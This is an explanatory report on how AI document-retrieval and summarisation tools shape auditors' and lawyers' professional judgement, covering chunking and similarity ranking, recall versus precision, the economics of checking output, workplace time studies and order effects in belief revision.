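# How AI document tools change professional judgement and the oversight they need

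## What do AI document tools do?

An AI document tool finds, sorts or summarises documents, or extracts information from them, for a person who will draw the conclusions. Auditors use these tools to pick out risky contracts or condense a year of board minutes. Lawyers use them to search case law and find particular clauses in long agreements. Most current tools combine a large language model with ordinary software such as a search index. A large language model is a program that generates text from statistical patterns in its training data.

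Auditors and lawyers have always had to choose which documents to read closely. An AI document tool makes part of that choice for them, and much of its selection depends on settings and rankings they never see. The professional still signs the audit opinion or gives the legal advice, but the quality of that opinion or advice depends partly on how the tool selected the evidence.

Suppose a lawyer represents a manufacturer that wants to leave a supply agreement because it cannot agree on next year's price with the supplier. The supplier has not breached the agreement. The lawyer uploads the agreement and asks an AI document tool for the termination clauses.

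### Splitting and indexing the files

The tool first cuts each file into passages, which engineers call chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers who build document search into their own products, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 400 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. These lists make up the index.

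Users do not see where the tool cuts a document at this step, but the choice affects what it finds. A clause that permits exit "in the circumstances in Schedule 4" loses most of its meaning in a chunk that does not contain Schedule 4. Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, compared 36 ways of cutting documents in six subject areas, keeping the five top-ranked passages each time. On legal texts, pairs of adjacent paragraphs did best. A fully relevant passage ranked first for about 35% of queries and appeared in the top five for about 78%. Starting a new chunk wherever the meaning seemed to shift reached only about 17% and 54%. A language model graded the relevance, which is a weakness of the test. The 78% also includes every query that returned at least one fully relevant passage, so a lawyer who needs every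 termination clause would want a stricter measure.

One remedy for lost context is to attach some of it to each chunk. *StrucChunk* (2026) describes a method that labels every chunk with its position in the document's hierarchy. On the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, the method covered every section with 40.3% fewer chunks than a common alternative. The GDPR has numbered articles, so it is an easier test than a contract with ten years of amendments.

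Some material may never reach the index. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to a product that OpenAI planned to shut down in August 2026, listed images of charts and tables among the content the tool could not yet parse. The search would have missed a price table pasted into the agreement as a picture.

### Ranking passages by similarity

An AI document tool may reword a lawyer's request before searching, which can lose part of the question. OpenAI offers a setting that rewrites requests to suit the search engine. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a question about the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials becomes "safety regulations for hazardous materials", which leaves out transport.

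The tool next converts the request into numbers and compares it with every chunk. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. For a request *q* and a passage *p*:

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

A result closer to 1 means the embedding model rates the two texts as more alike. The tool can therefore match texts that have similar meanings but no words in common. In OpenAI's illustration, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the first lunar landing that shares no words with it, and 28% against a sentence about eating a moon cake that shares several.

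In principle, then, the tool can connect "walk away" with termination, but in practice other features of a document also affect its ranking. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested ranking models on pairs of documents that differed in one controlled respect, using 250 queries for each kind of pair. The models favoured shorter documents, documents with the key sentence near the start, and documents that spelled a name exactly as the query did. When a decoy combined several of these features but lacked the answer, the models preferred the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. That figure comes from older models, encyclopedic text and decoys designed to win, so it does not estimate how a contract search performs. But the preference for literal matches would lower the ranking of a clause in colloquial wording.

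More recent models show a related bias. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers and found that they favour passages mentioning an answer the model already scores as likely over passages that support a valid alternative. Their tests used simple facts, so they don't show whether the effect carries over to contracts. If it does, a standard exit clause would have an advantage over an unusual one.

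Many tools also run a keyword search and combine the two rankings, and the developer sets the weight of each. Giving keywords more weight would push "walk away" further down the list.

### Keeping the top few

In this simplified example, the agreement yields five passages and the tool passes the three highest-scoring ones to the language model. The scores are illustrative.

| Rank | Passage | Score | Termination clause? | Kept? |
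|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either party may terminate for material breach. | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The buyer may terminate if the supplier becomes insolvent. | 0.79 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | This agreement terminates if the supplier loses its export licence. | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | If the parties have not agreed a price by 1 March, either party may walk away. | 0.48 | Yes | No |
| 5 | The supplier warrants that the goods match the specification. | 0.20 | No | No |

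The client cannot use any of the first three clauses, because the supplier is solvent, licensed and not in breach. The client could leave the contract under the fourth, but the lawyer does not see that clause.

The tool's recall, the share of relevant documents (here, passages) that it found, was three of four, or 75%. Its precision, the share of selected passages that were relevant, was three of three, or 100%. If the tool had kept all five passages, recall would have risen to 100% and precision would have fallen to 80%.

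Precision is easier to check than recall. The lawyer can judge precision by reading the three passages on the screen, but she can't judge recall unless she knows about the fourth clause, which the output omits. Recall also counts every clause equally, so a score of 75% doesn't show that the missing clause decides the case.

Real tools keep more than three passages. OpenAI returns at most 10 by default and lets developers raise the limit to 50. Its older Assistants tool passed on up to 20 chunks, within a budget of 16,000 tokens for most models. A higher limit makes the correct passage more likely to be included, but with diminishing returns. In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), one embedding model placed the correct item first in 56% of cases, in the top five in 84% and in the top ten in 90%. Longer lists can also make the model's answer worse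 by including passages of low relevance.

It is also hard to decide what counts as relevant. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) is a test of contract clause retrieval with 114 queries and more than 126,000 query-clause pairs, each rated from one to five stars. A three-star clause is relevant for some purposes and useless for others, so any recall figure depends on the rating at which a clause is counted as relevant. Wang and colleagues found that a search followed by re-ranking with a language model gave promising results but still fell well short of what complex legal work needs.

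Some tools avoid the cut-off by giving the language model the whole document. This removes the ranking problem, but some selection still happens because a model has finite capacity and attends to some parts of a long text more than others.

### Extracting, sorting, summarising and citing

Extraction copies specified content, such as a date or a clause, from a document into a structured record. For the lawyer, the record might have one column for the ground of termination and another for the notice period. Someone chose those columns, and the record omits any content that doesn't fit them. An empty notice period cell could mean that the agreement contains no notice period, or that the tool discarded the passage containing it.

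Auditors use the same technique to sort documents. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published by the United Kingdom's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, describes a hypothetical tool that chooses which revenue contracts an auditor will test. A language model reads each contract and extracts signs of risk. Some are simple, such as a refund term or an unusually long contract. Others require evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, and the model assesses each of these using a separate prewritten instruction. Another component then combines the weighted signs into a risk score for each contract, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold.

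The auditor can see which signs the tool found in each contract, but the firm sets the weights and the threshold centrally with its technical specialists. A slightly higher threshold would send fewer contracts for testing. The FRC also has the firm write its extraction instructions to allow for contracts that use different terms for the same thing, which is the "walk away" problem in another setting.

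Summarising involves judging what is important, even when nobody has spelled out the criteria. A model told only to summarise a complex document may shorten every part by a similar amount, even though a few parts matter far more to the audit. In the FRC's board-minutes example, the firm therefore lists the matters an auditor cares about and instructs the model to include any item whose relevance is uncertain. The model summarises each meeting separately, looks across all the minutes for themes that emerge only over the full period, and merges the results. It can still omit relevant material, distort its meaning or emphasis, or fabricate content (which many people call hallucination).

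Citations help with some of these failures. In the FRC's example, the tool gives each passage a fixed identifier before summarising, and the model must cite the passage behind every statement. A reviewer can then go straight from a doubtful sentence to its source. Omissions are harder to catch this way. OpenAI's *File search* explains that the answer includes references to files, but the search results are returned only if the developer requests them. The lawyer could check all three citations and find them accurate without learning about the fourth clause.

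### Tools that plan their own steps

In the simplest design, a person makes a request and the tool runs a fixed sequence of steps. Even then, the model may make some choices. In OpenAI's current file search, for example, it decides whether to search the files at all. An agentic tool works towards a goal without a human instruction for each step. A language model acting as orchestrator interprets the goal, plans the steps, combines the results and decides whether to try again.

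This could help the lawyer. An agentic tool might search for "termination", find a yearly price review in the agreement, and run a second search for what happens when the review fails. It would then probably find the fourth clause. It might equally stop after the first search and return only three clauses. The plan is now another choice that the user may not see. The FRC also describes a slower failure, in which the system repeatedly compresses its notes to save space until its version of the goal no longer matches the one the user set.

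Autonomy is a matter of degree. The FRC's contract tool can refer an uncertain clause to a human without being prompted, but people designed the whole workflow in which it does this.

### Where the professional comes in

Professional judgement means using training and experience to decide what evidence means, whether there is enough of it and what to do next. It requires domain expertise, which is knowledge of the field and the case, such as accounting standards, case law or a client's business. Domain expertise is different from knowledge of AI, since an engineer who understands embeddings thoroughly may not know that a price-review clause can end a contract.

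Review is a person's examination of a tool's finished output. Oversight is the broader term and covers all human supervision, including setting the task, intervening while the tool runs and reviewing what it produces. (The FRC uses "oversight" more narrowly, for the supervision of agentic tools at points before the final output.)

Before the search begins, a lawyer who knows that exit rights often appear under other headings will ask for any right to leave the agreement, however the parties worded it. Using expertise this way is a form of oversight, and it may improve recall more than any later check. On review, the same lawyer might find it odd that a contract with annual price talks seems to have no provision for their failure, and go back to the full text. Once the clause turns up, the lawyer must still judge whether "walk away" ends the whole agreement or only the price negotiation, which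 a similarity score can't determine.

The auditor uses her expertise to help determine which contract terms signal a risk to revenue and how much weight each deserves. She exercises oversight when the tool refers an ambiguous term to her and she decides how to classify it. At review, the FRC's example requires her to ask whether the selection of contracts fits what she knows of the company, but not to recheck how every contract was classified. She then judges whether the tests on the selected contracts, together with other work, provide enough evidence about revenue. For both oversight and review, the FRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without challenging it enough.

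### How widely professionals use the tools

Public records give a partial picture of how these tools are used in law and government. Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 39% of the systems were in production and 44% in development, and 86% served internal purposes. A large share retrieve or summarise information or draft documents. One system highlights "essential details" for officers who assess employers' applications to hire foreign workers. The legal research tools Westlaw Edge with CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI are listed as pilots and are being compared with conventional human work. The register contains little information about how heavily staff rely on the systems. *Bureaucratic Silences*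 nevertheless argues that such systems shift officials' discretion from interpreting material to verifying it.

The available figures on AI in auditing come from the firms themselves. In April 2026, EY announced a global roll-out of agentic AI through a platform that it says serves 130,000 professionals on 160,000 audit engagements in more than 150 countries and territories. Those figures describe the platform's reach, not how many auditors use the agents or what they use them for. EY expects the technology to support all audit activities by 2028.

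KPMG (2026) announced the US launch of its system, KPMG Clara intelligence, on 17 November 2026. The firm reports that more than 125 US teams and 500 teams globally used the system during the year. It aims to deploy the system in all its private company audits in 2027 and to phase it in for public companies. According to KPMG, the system's agents do routine tasks and write the first draft of documentation, while auditors remain responsible for review and final judgement and spend more time on direction and supervision.

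## Where does the saved time go?

KPMG expects its auditors to spend more time on direction and supervision as AI agents take over routine work. A familiar economic argument supports this: when a tool makes information easier to get, people who know what to do with it become more valuable. The argument is sound but incomplete because it omits the work of checking the tool's output, and studies of working time only partly support it.

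### Cheap information and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction means using known information to generate new information, which includes sorting a contract into a category. Judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. A bank can use a machine to predict whether a card payment is fraudulent. If the prediction is uncertain, the bank also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by approving a thief.

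In their model a decision maker chooses an action *x* without knowing the true state of the world, *θ*. The payoff is *u*(*x*, *θ*), and a prediction *s* changes the probabilities of the possible states. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

max over *x* of ∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ* | *s*)

Here *F*(*θ* | *s*) is the probability distribution of the state *θ* given the prediction *s*. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it takes a person time and effort to discover the payoff function *u*, which standard decision theory treats as known.

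An invented example shows why prediction and judgement might raise each other's value. A client can keep its present supplier, which is worth 6, or switch to a new one, which is worth 10 if the switch suits the business and 0 if it doesn't. The new supplier's contract is equally likely to have a fixed or a floating price. For each kind of price, there is an independent 50% chance that switching would suit the client. A document tool can identify the kind of price in the contract, and an adviser can work out whether switching would suit the client under each kind.

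| Help available | Best policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay | 6 |
| Tool only | Stay | 6 |
| Adviser only | Switch if it would suit the client under both prices | 7 |
| Tool and adviser | Switch if it would suit the client under the actual price | 8 |

The adviser adds 1 unit of value without the tool and 2 with it, so the tool doubles the value of her judgement. The tool alone adds nothing, because the client learns the price but not whether that price is suitable. Economists call two inputs complements when each makes the other more valuable.

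But if the adviser charged more than 2, the client would do without her, and the tool would then be worthless. Agrawal and colleagues similarly find that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. They also find that as judgement improves, the accuracy of predictions matters more relative to how often they are available. A skilled lawyer would therefore have more reason than a careless one to want a tool with few errors.

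The model also assumes that only people can exercise judgement. Agrawal and colleagues defended this by arguing that AI had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments, to work out what a person values. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reply in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that agentic systems increasingly take on the judgement that such models reserve for people. The FRC's hypothetical contract tool offers a test of this disagreement. Its language model assesses when control of the goods passes, which sounds like judgement but counts as prediction in the 2019 model. Under that model, the judgement is in setting the risk weights, which people still do.

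But those people work at the centre of the firm, not on individual audits. Even if judgement becomes more valuable, the professional who used to gather the information may not be the one who exercises it. Agrawal and colleagues similarly suggest that once a machine reads the scan, the decision about a biopsy might pass from the radiologist to another doctor or a new kind of specialist. They also show that in complex settings, the effect of better prediction on judgement depends heavily on whether it allows the firm to automate the decision altogether.

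The word "judgment" is also ambiguous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people use it both for setting goals and payoffs and for the skill of evaluating output. Professional judgement includes both, since an auditor decides how much a possible misstatement matters and whether her evidence is good enough. The 2019 argument explains why a tool might increase the value of her views about what matters, but a firm can learn little from it about how many hours she will need to establish that the tool's output is reliable.

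Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since made a more qualified claim. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) assumes that cognitive tools replace the skill of carrying out a task, and concludes that whether they complement judgement depends on the type of judgement. They find that the tools always complement one type, the ability to recognise an opportunity to start or improve a process. The lawyer with the supply agreement uses something like this ability when she suspects that a clause is missing and searches again.

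### Expert and inexpert tasks

A rise in the value of judgement need not mean higher pay or more jobs. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the most expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment grows and pay falls.

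The main example in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with reconciliation and problem-solving. It also took over inventory clerks' pricing and tracking calculations and left them with counting and stocking. The paper reports that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%.

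The same pattern appears across the 303 American occupations they studied. They estimated the expertise each task required from how specialised the words in its official description were, then identified the tasks each occupation had gained or lost over four decades. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's required expertise was associated with an 18% rise in wages. This is good evidence about older software, but specialised vocabulary is an indirect measure of expertise, and almost all of the period predates large language models.

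Auditing and law fit some of the theory's assumptions poorly. Autor and Thompson assume that every worker in an occupation does all of its remaining tasks, but in an audit, juniors gather much of the evidence and seniors make most of the judgements. They recognise that a task can be simple in one job and expert in another. Proofreading, for instance, is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant. On that reasoning, a document tool could remove the simplest part of a senior auditor's job and the most expert part of a junior's, with opposite effects on the two.

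Autor and Thompson also assume that when an occupation's work becomes 1% cheaper, customers buy more than 1% more of it. That seems doubtful for a statutory audit, which a company needs once a year whatever the price. They accept that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because higher productivity satisfied the demand for their work.

A third assumption, and the most important one for document tools, is that once a machine takes over a task, nobody needs expertise in it any more. This is reasonable for arithmetic, since an accountant who trusts her spreadsheet has no reason to add up the columns again. It is much less reasonable for a contract search, which can miss a clause without any visible sign. Somebody has to check the search, and that person needs to know what a good search would have found.

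### What checking costs

In an invented example, a job takes 60 hours of gathering by juniors at £50 an hour and 40 hours of judgement by seniors at £200 an hour. It costs £3,000 plus £8,000, or £11,000. A document tool then cuts gathering to 10 hours but adds 15 hours of checking. These figures leave out the price of the tool.

| | Before the tool | Seniors check | Juniors check |
|---|---|---|---|
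| Gathering (junior) | 60 hours, £3,000 | 10 hours, £500 | 10 hours, £500 |
| Checking | None | 15 hours, £3,000 | 15 hours, £750 |
| Judgement (senior) | 40 hours, £8,000 | 40 hours, £8,000 | 40 hours, £8,000 |
| **Total** | **100 hours, £11,000** | **65 hours, £11,500** | **65 hours, £9,250** |

Total hours fall by 35% in both cases. If seniors must do the checking, the job nevertheless costs £500 more than before. If juniors can do it, the job costs £1,750 less. The tool saves money only if:

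gathering hours saved × gatherer's rate > checking hours × checker's rate

The left-hand side is 50 × £50, or £2,500. That pays for 50 hours of a junior's checking but only 12.5 hours of a senior's. If the firm split the 15 hours between juniors and seniors, it would save money as long as seniors did less than about 11 hours 40 minutes. So the return on the tool depends on which checks juniors can make.

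Senior time may also be scarce, regardless of how much it costs. Before the firm bought the tool, a senior working 1,600 hours a year could do the judgement work on 40 of these jobs, at 40 hours each. If she also had to check the tool's output, each job would take 55 of her hours and she could complete only 29. The firm would do fewer jobs unless it hired more seniors, even though the total hours on each job had fallen by a third.

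The example also shows a weakness in the claim that time moves to judgement. Judgement takes 40 of the 100 hours before the tool and 40 of the 65 hours afterwards, so its share rises from 40% to about 62% even though staff spend no more time on it. A firm could truthfully report that its staff now spend a much larger share of their time on judgement when it has only cut the time they spend on other work.

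Better tools might reduce the 15 hours. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms buy and combine AI services, distinguishes two reasons why checking can take a lot of work. One is that nobody has yet invested in good tools for evaluating the output, and this work should shrink as those tools improve. The other is that checking itself requires legal or audit judgement, and this work should persist. Citations reduce the first kind of work, but they help much less when a reviewer has to decide whether the cited passages together provide enough evidence.

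Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating work falls as computing power grows, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall, so output that nobody can afford to verify accumulates. Their argument is theoretical, and they rather quickly dismiss using AI to check AI because the two systems may share blind spots. Still, the temptation they identify is present in the £11,000 example, where the firm that needs seniors to check could cut its bill from £11,500 to £8,500 by not checking at all, and the client might never notice.

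### Accountants who chose to use AI

The most direct evidence on how accountants' time changes comes from research by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a company that makes AI accounting software to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The software can classify transactions, summarise contracts and detect anomalies in the books.

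According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants who used AI moved about 8.5% of their time (roughly 3.4 hours in a 40-hour week) from routine data entry to "high-value tasks" such as business communication and quality assurance. They also closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed. In *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, Murray (2025) illustrates the extra detail with a broad payroll category that the software helps to divide into bonuses, benefits and meals.

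This evidence supports the claim that time moves away from routine work, but it is weaker support for the claim that the time goes to judgement. Talking to clients may not involve judgement, and quality assurance may include checking what the software did. Accountancy Age's *The rise of the thinking accountant in an AI world* (2025) reports that ACCA, an international professional body for accountants, advises firms to think about quality, outcomes and trust instead of dividing work into high-value and low-value tasks. This is good advice for work with documents, because a lawyer who reads a whole contract to find one clause also learns how the deal works, and may need that knowledge later when she gives her opinion.

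Much of the benefit also seems to have gone into handling more work. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that accountants using AI in the same study handled 55% more clients a week and logged 21% more billable hours. If both figures describe the same accountants over the same period, billed time per client was about 22% lower, though clients may have received better service in that time.

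Choi and Xie also looked at what accountants do when the software gives its suggestions a low confidence score. Murray reports that senior accountants tended to step in when confidence dropped, while juniors were more likely to accept suggestions marked as uncertain. Less experienced accountants may also under-use the software's suggestions, and so gain less from it, according to a passage from the paper quoted in CFO Dive. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers' concern that accountants in general tend to follow the software on uncertain transactions, so the difference between seniors and juniors is one of degree. In the £11,000 example, then, part of the saving from using junior checkers may come from checks that don't work.

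None of these comparisons shows what AI would do for a typical accountant, because the firms in the study had chosen to adopt the software and may already have been better managed or faster growing. Choi and Xie first registered the project as a randomised controlled trial in *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (2024). In the updated registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), they acknowledged that firms were choosing for themselves whether to use AI, and they planned a separate experiment with about 300 accountants to address part of this problem. The results on time and clients come from the field data, not from that experiment.

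The survey sample was also narrow. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post by the economist Murray, notes that nine of the 277 accountants worked for a firm partnering with the researchers and that almost all the others used that firm's software. Only about 10% of those surveyed used AI in their daily routines, and 62% worried about errors. Most of the use was in bookkeeping. Murray describes audit, tax strategy and valuation as largely untouched, so the study covers the part of accounting where checking a single output is probably easiest.

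### Time savings in other workplaces

Workers can also use saved time to rest. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Around half reported little or no change.

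Suh and Oh also asked workers to rate their current output against a baseline of 100 for their output before they used AI. If people put the saved time into more work, those who saved the most time should have increased their output the most. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure during the working day. Over a third of users reported a fall in output, and some said they were not yet used to the tools.

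The survey is broad, but it relies on workers' own estimates, and its output question was about volume, so a lawyer who wrote the same number of opinions but thought harder about each would show no gain. It still gives some reason to doubt that saved time moves to judgement automatically. The survey also found larger time savings among less experienced workers, whereas Choi and Xie found larger performance gains among experienced accountants. Both findings can be true, because a junior who accepts every suggestion will save time without necessarily doing better work.

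Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose a document task or a data task, completed a baseline test, and then worked with or without an AI tool, depending on random assignment. The document task involved answering questions about an insurance company's report on its solvency and financial condition, and the data task used a large insurance dataset.

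| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document task, quality score | 2.21 | 1.89 | 17% better |
| Document task, average time | 33 minutes | 50 minutes | 34% faster |
| Data task, score out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 12% worse |
| Data task, average time | – | – | No significant difference |

The same organisation therefore got a clear gain on one task and a loss on the other, using tools built on the same model, GPT-4o. That model is now old, so the effect sizes are probably out of date, but the variation within the document task may be more durable. Staff with AI did well when the answer was in one section of the report and less well when they had to collate information from the whole document, as much audit and legal work requires. People with weak baseline scores gained the most, which suggests that the tool partly made up for a lack of skill in reading such documents.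 But Fitzpatrick and colleagues assumed no background in insurance, and they did not study what the staff would have done with the 17 minutes they saved.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms through their ordinary work. Half of them received Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, meeting and document software. Over six months, access to Copilot reduced the time workers spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week, counting those who seldom or never used it. The estimated reduction was 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, for workers who became regular users because they were given access.

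Regular users also gained about four hours a week in long blocks free from email, the kind of time difficult judgement needs. The researchers could not see what people did with it. They found suggestive evidence that users finished documents 5% to 25% faster, but no change in time spent in meetings and no significant increase in the number of documents written. They read this as a sign that workers had not taken on new responsibilities. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the random assignment and automatic activity records make the results more credible than a vendor's survey would be.

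The most likely explanation for the modest change is that workers can change their own email habits but can't redesign their jobs. The median participant had only one close colleague with access to Copilot. An audit firm that wants saved hours to go into judgement will probably have to change budgets and assign different work, since people left to themselves seem to use the time in many ways.

### What people did in KPMG's AI audit

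KPMG has tried such a redesign in an experiment called Project Exponential. The Irish Times (2026), carrying a Financial Times article, reports that the firm used more than 100 AI agents to audit an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London. KPMG's accountants audited the same company conventionally at the same time, and the firm relied only on their audit when it signed off the accounts.

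The agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work and drafted conclusions. They could also suggest next steps. Staff set the agents' objectives and supplied information about the company's business and previous audits. They checked the work periodically, then challenged the agents' conclusions before finalising the experimental opinion, which an audit partner signed off. In one area a person had to intervene because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents.

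Most of the human work therefore came at the beginning and end of the audit. Catalini and colleagues predict this arrangement, which they call a "sandwich", in which people define the intent, machines carry out the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. But KPMG's staff also had work to do in the middle, where they made periodic checks and had to intervene. Recognising that the regulations didn't match took knowledge of both the rules and the company.

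The account comes almost entirely from KPMG. Cath Burnet, its head of audit in the UK, said that the AI went much deeper than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked better questions. KPMG didn't name the company or give the questions, so outsiders can't judge either claim. It also declined to give the exact size of the team, saying only that two partners and a director worked with senior managers and junior staff to build and run the agents. Without the hours for each rank, outsiders can't tell whether people spent more time on judgement than the conventional team did, or whether expensive checking by senior staff used up the savings.

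KPMG plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits, although Burnet said that few companies yet have data clean enough for the agents. The firm sees clear opportunities to save time but would not say whether it will reduce its fees. KPMG International has already negotiated lower fees from its own auditor by arguing that AI would make the work cheaper. If other clients do the same, firms will have less money to pay for extra hours of judgement.

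## Does the tool's choice of documents shape the conclusion?

In KPMG's experiment, the agents gathered the evidence and drafted conclusions, and the staff then challenged them. This division of labour is easy to defend if gathering and organising evidence does not influence the professional's judgement. European Union law regulates some preparatory tasks less strictly on similar reasoning.

A search tool returns documents and leaves the conclusion to the reader, so it is neutral in a weak sense. An audit opinion depends on the stronger claim that a competent reader would reach the same conclusion from any reasonable selection of documents in the file. Researchers can test this by giving similar readers versions of the same material that differ in what they leave out, what they put first, what they stress, and how they group or label the material. Psychologists and accounting researchers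 ran such tests long before AI document tools existed, starting with the order of the evidence.

### What comes first

The belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in 1992, describes how people revise a belief as evidence arrives one item at a time. The reader treats her current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item. In simplified form, with belief *S* on a scale from 0 to 1 and an item of strength *s*:

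after favourable evidence: new *S* = *S* + *s*(1 − *S*)

after unfavourable evidence: new *S* = *S* − *sS*

Unfavourable evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and favourable evidence raises a weak belief more than a strong one. For example, an auditor might start with a belief of 0.5 that a client's controls would prevent a material error, then read two favourable and two unfavourable items, each with a strength of 0.4.

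| Order | Start | After item 1 | After item 2 | After item 3 | After item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable items first | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Unfavourable items first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The same four items leave her fairly doubtful or fairly confident, depending on which pair came last. Psychologists call this a recency effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied to auditors the prediction that order makes no difference when all the evidence points the same way.

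Lew, Jensen and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, gave 57 auditors two favourable and two unfavourable items about a company's controls, in one order or the other, and asked for a revised belief after each item. They found a recency effect, meaning that later items had more influence. Experience seems to help, since *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) reports that it reduced the effect in an audit setting. Training may help less. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), the effect persisted among people who had been given training to help them understand the task.

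These experiments used short series and asked for a new judgement at every step. Hogarth and Einhorn expected early items to carry more weight in long series, because people tire and adjust less as they go on. A lawyer reading through 50 search results is closer to the long series, so the results at the top may influence her more than those at the bottom.

Recent experiments with AI summaries also suggest that what people read first matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States to judge four products they might buy for a friend. Everyone began with the seller's description. One group then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four real reviews, and the other group read the reviews before the summary. The researchers edited the summaries to make some favourable and some unfavourable, so a summary could contradict the reviews.

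They estimated that a summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points towards its verdict on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. Reviews could therefore overturn an impression created by a summary, but a summary seldom overturned one formed from reviews. If the same holds for contracts, a lawyer who reads the summary and then the agreement has a good chance of correcting a false first impression, but there is a risk that she will stop after the summary.

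Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, yet it had the larger influence in about 27%. Choosing a dog lead for a friend is very different from signing an audit opinion, but the finding is a reason to be cautious when professionals say a summary didn't sway them.

A larger experiment found that position had a weaker effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Moving the AI summary from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but the difference was statistically clear only for summaries that stressed harms. Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

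### What the tool leaves out

The tool's omissions would do less harm if readers could allow for them. To do that, readers would need to know how the tool chose the documents, because the selection rule determines how much the documents it selected can prove.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any of a client's 50 sales contracts contains a side term that would delay revenue. She thinks it equally likely that none do and that ten do. The tool gives her five of the contracts, and none of the five contains such a term.

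| How the tool chose the five | Chance of five clean contracts if ten of the 50 have side terms | Belief she should now have that all 50 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31% | 76% |
| Most similar to the standard contract | Close to 100% | About 50% |
| Highest risk, ranked perfectly | 0% | 100% |

She could be reading the same five contracts in every row. They are moderate evidence if the tool picked them at random, and proof if it ranked contracts perfectly by risk. If it picked the most typical contracts, she learns almost nothing from them, because contracts with side terms would have ranked low.

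So how the tool selects documents is part of the evidence. Five contracts chosen by a good risk-based tool are better evidence than five chosen at random. The auditor goes wrong when she doesn't know how the tool chose the contracts and gives five typical ones as much weight as five risky ones. Similarity ranking makes that mistake more likely because it favours standard wording.

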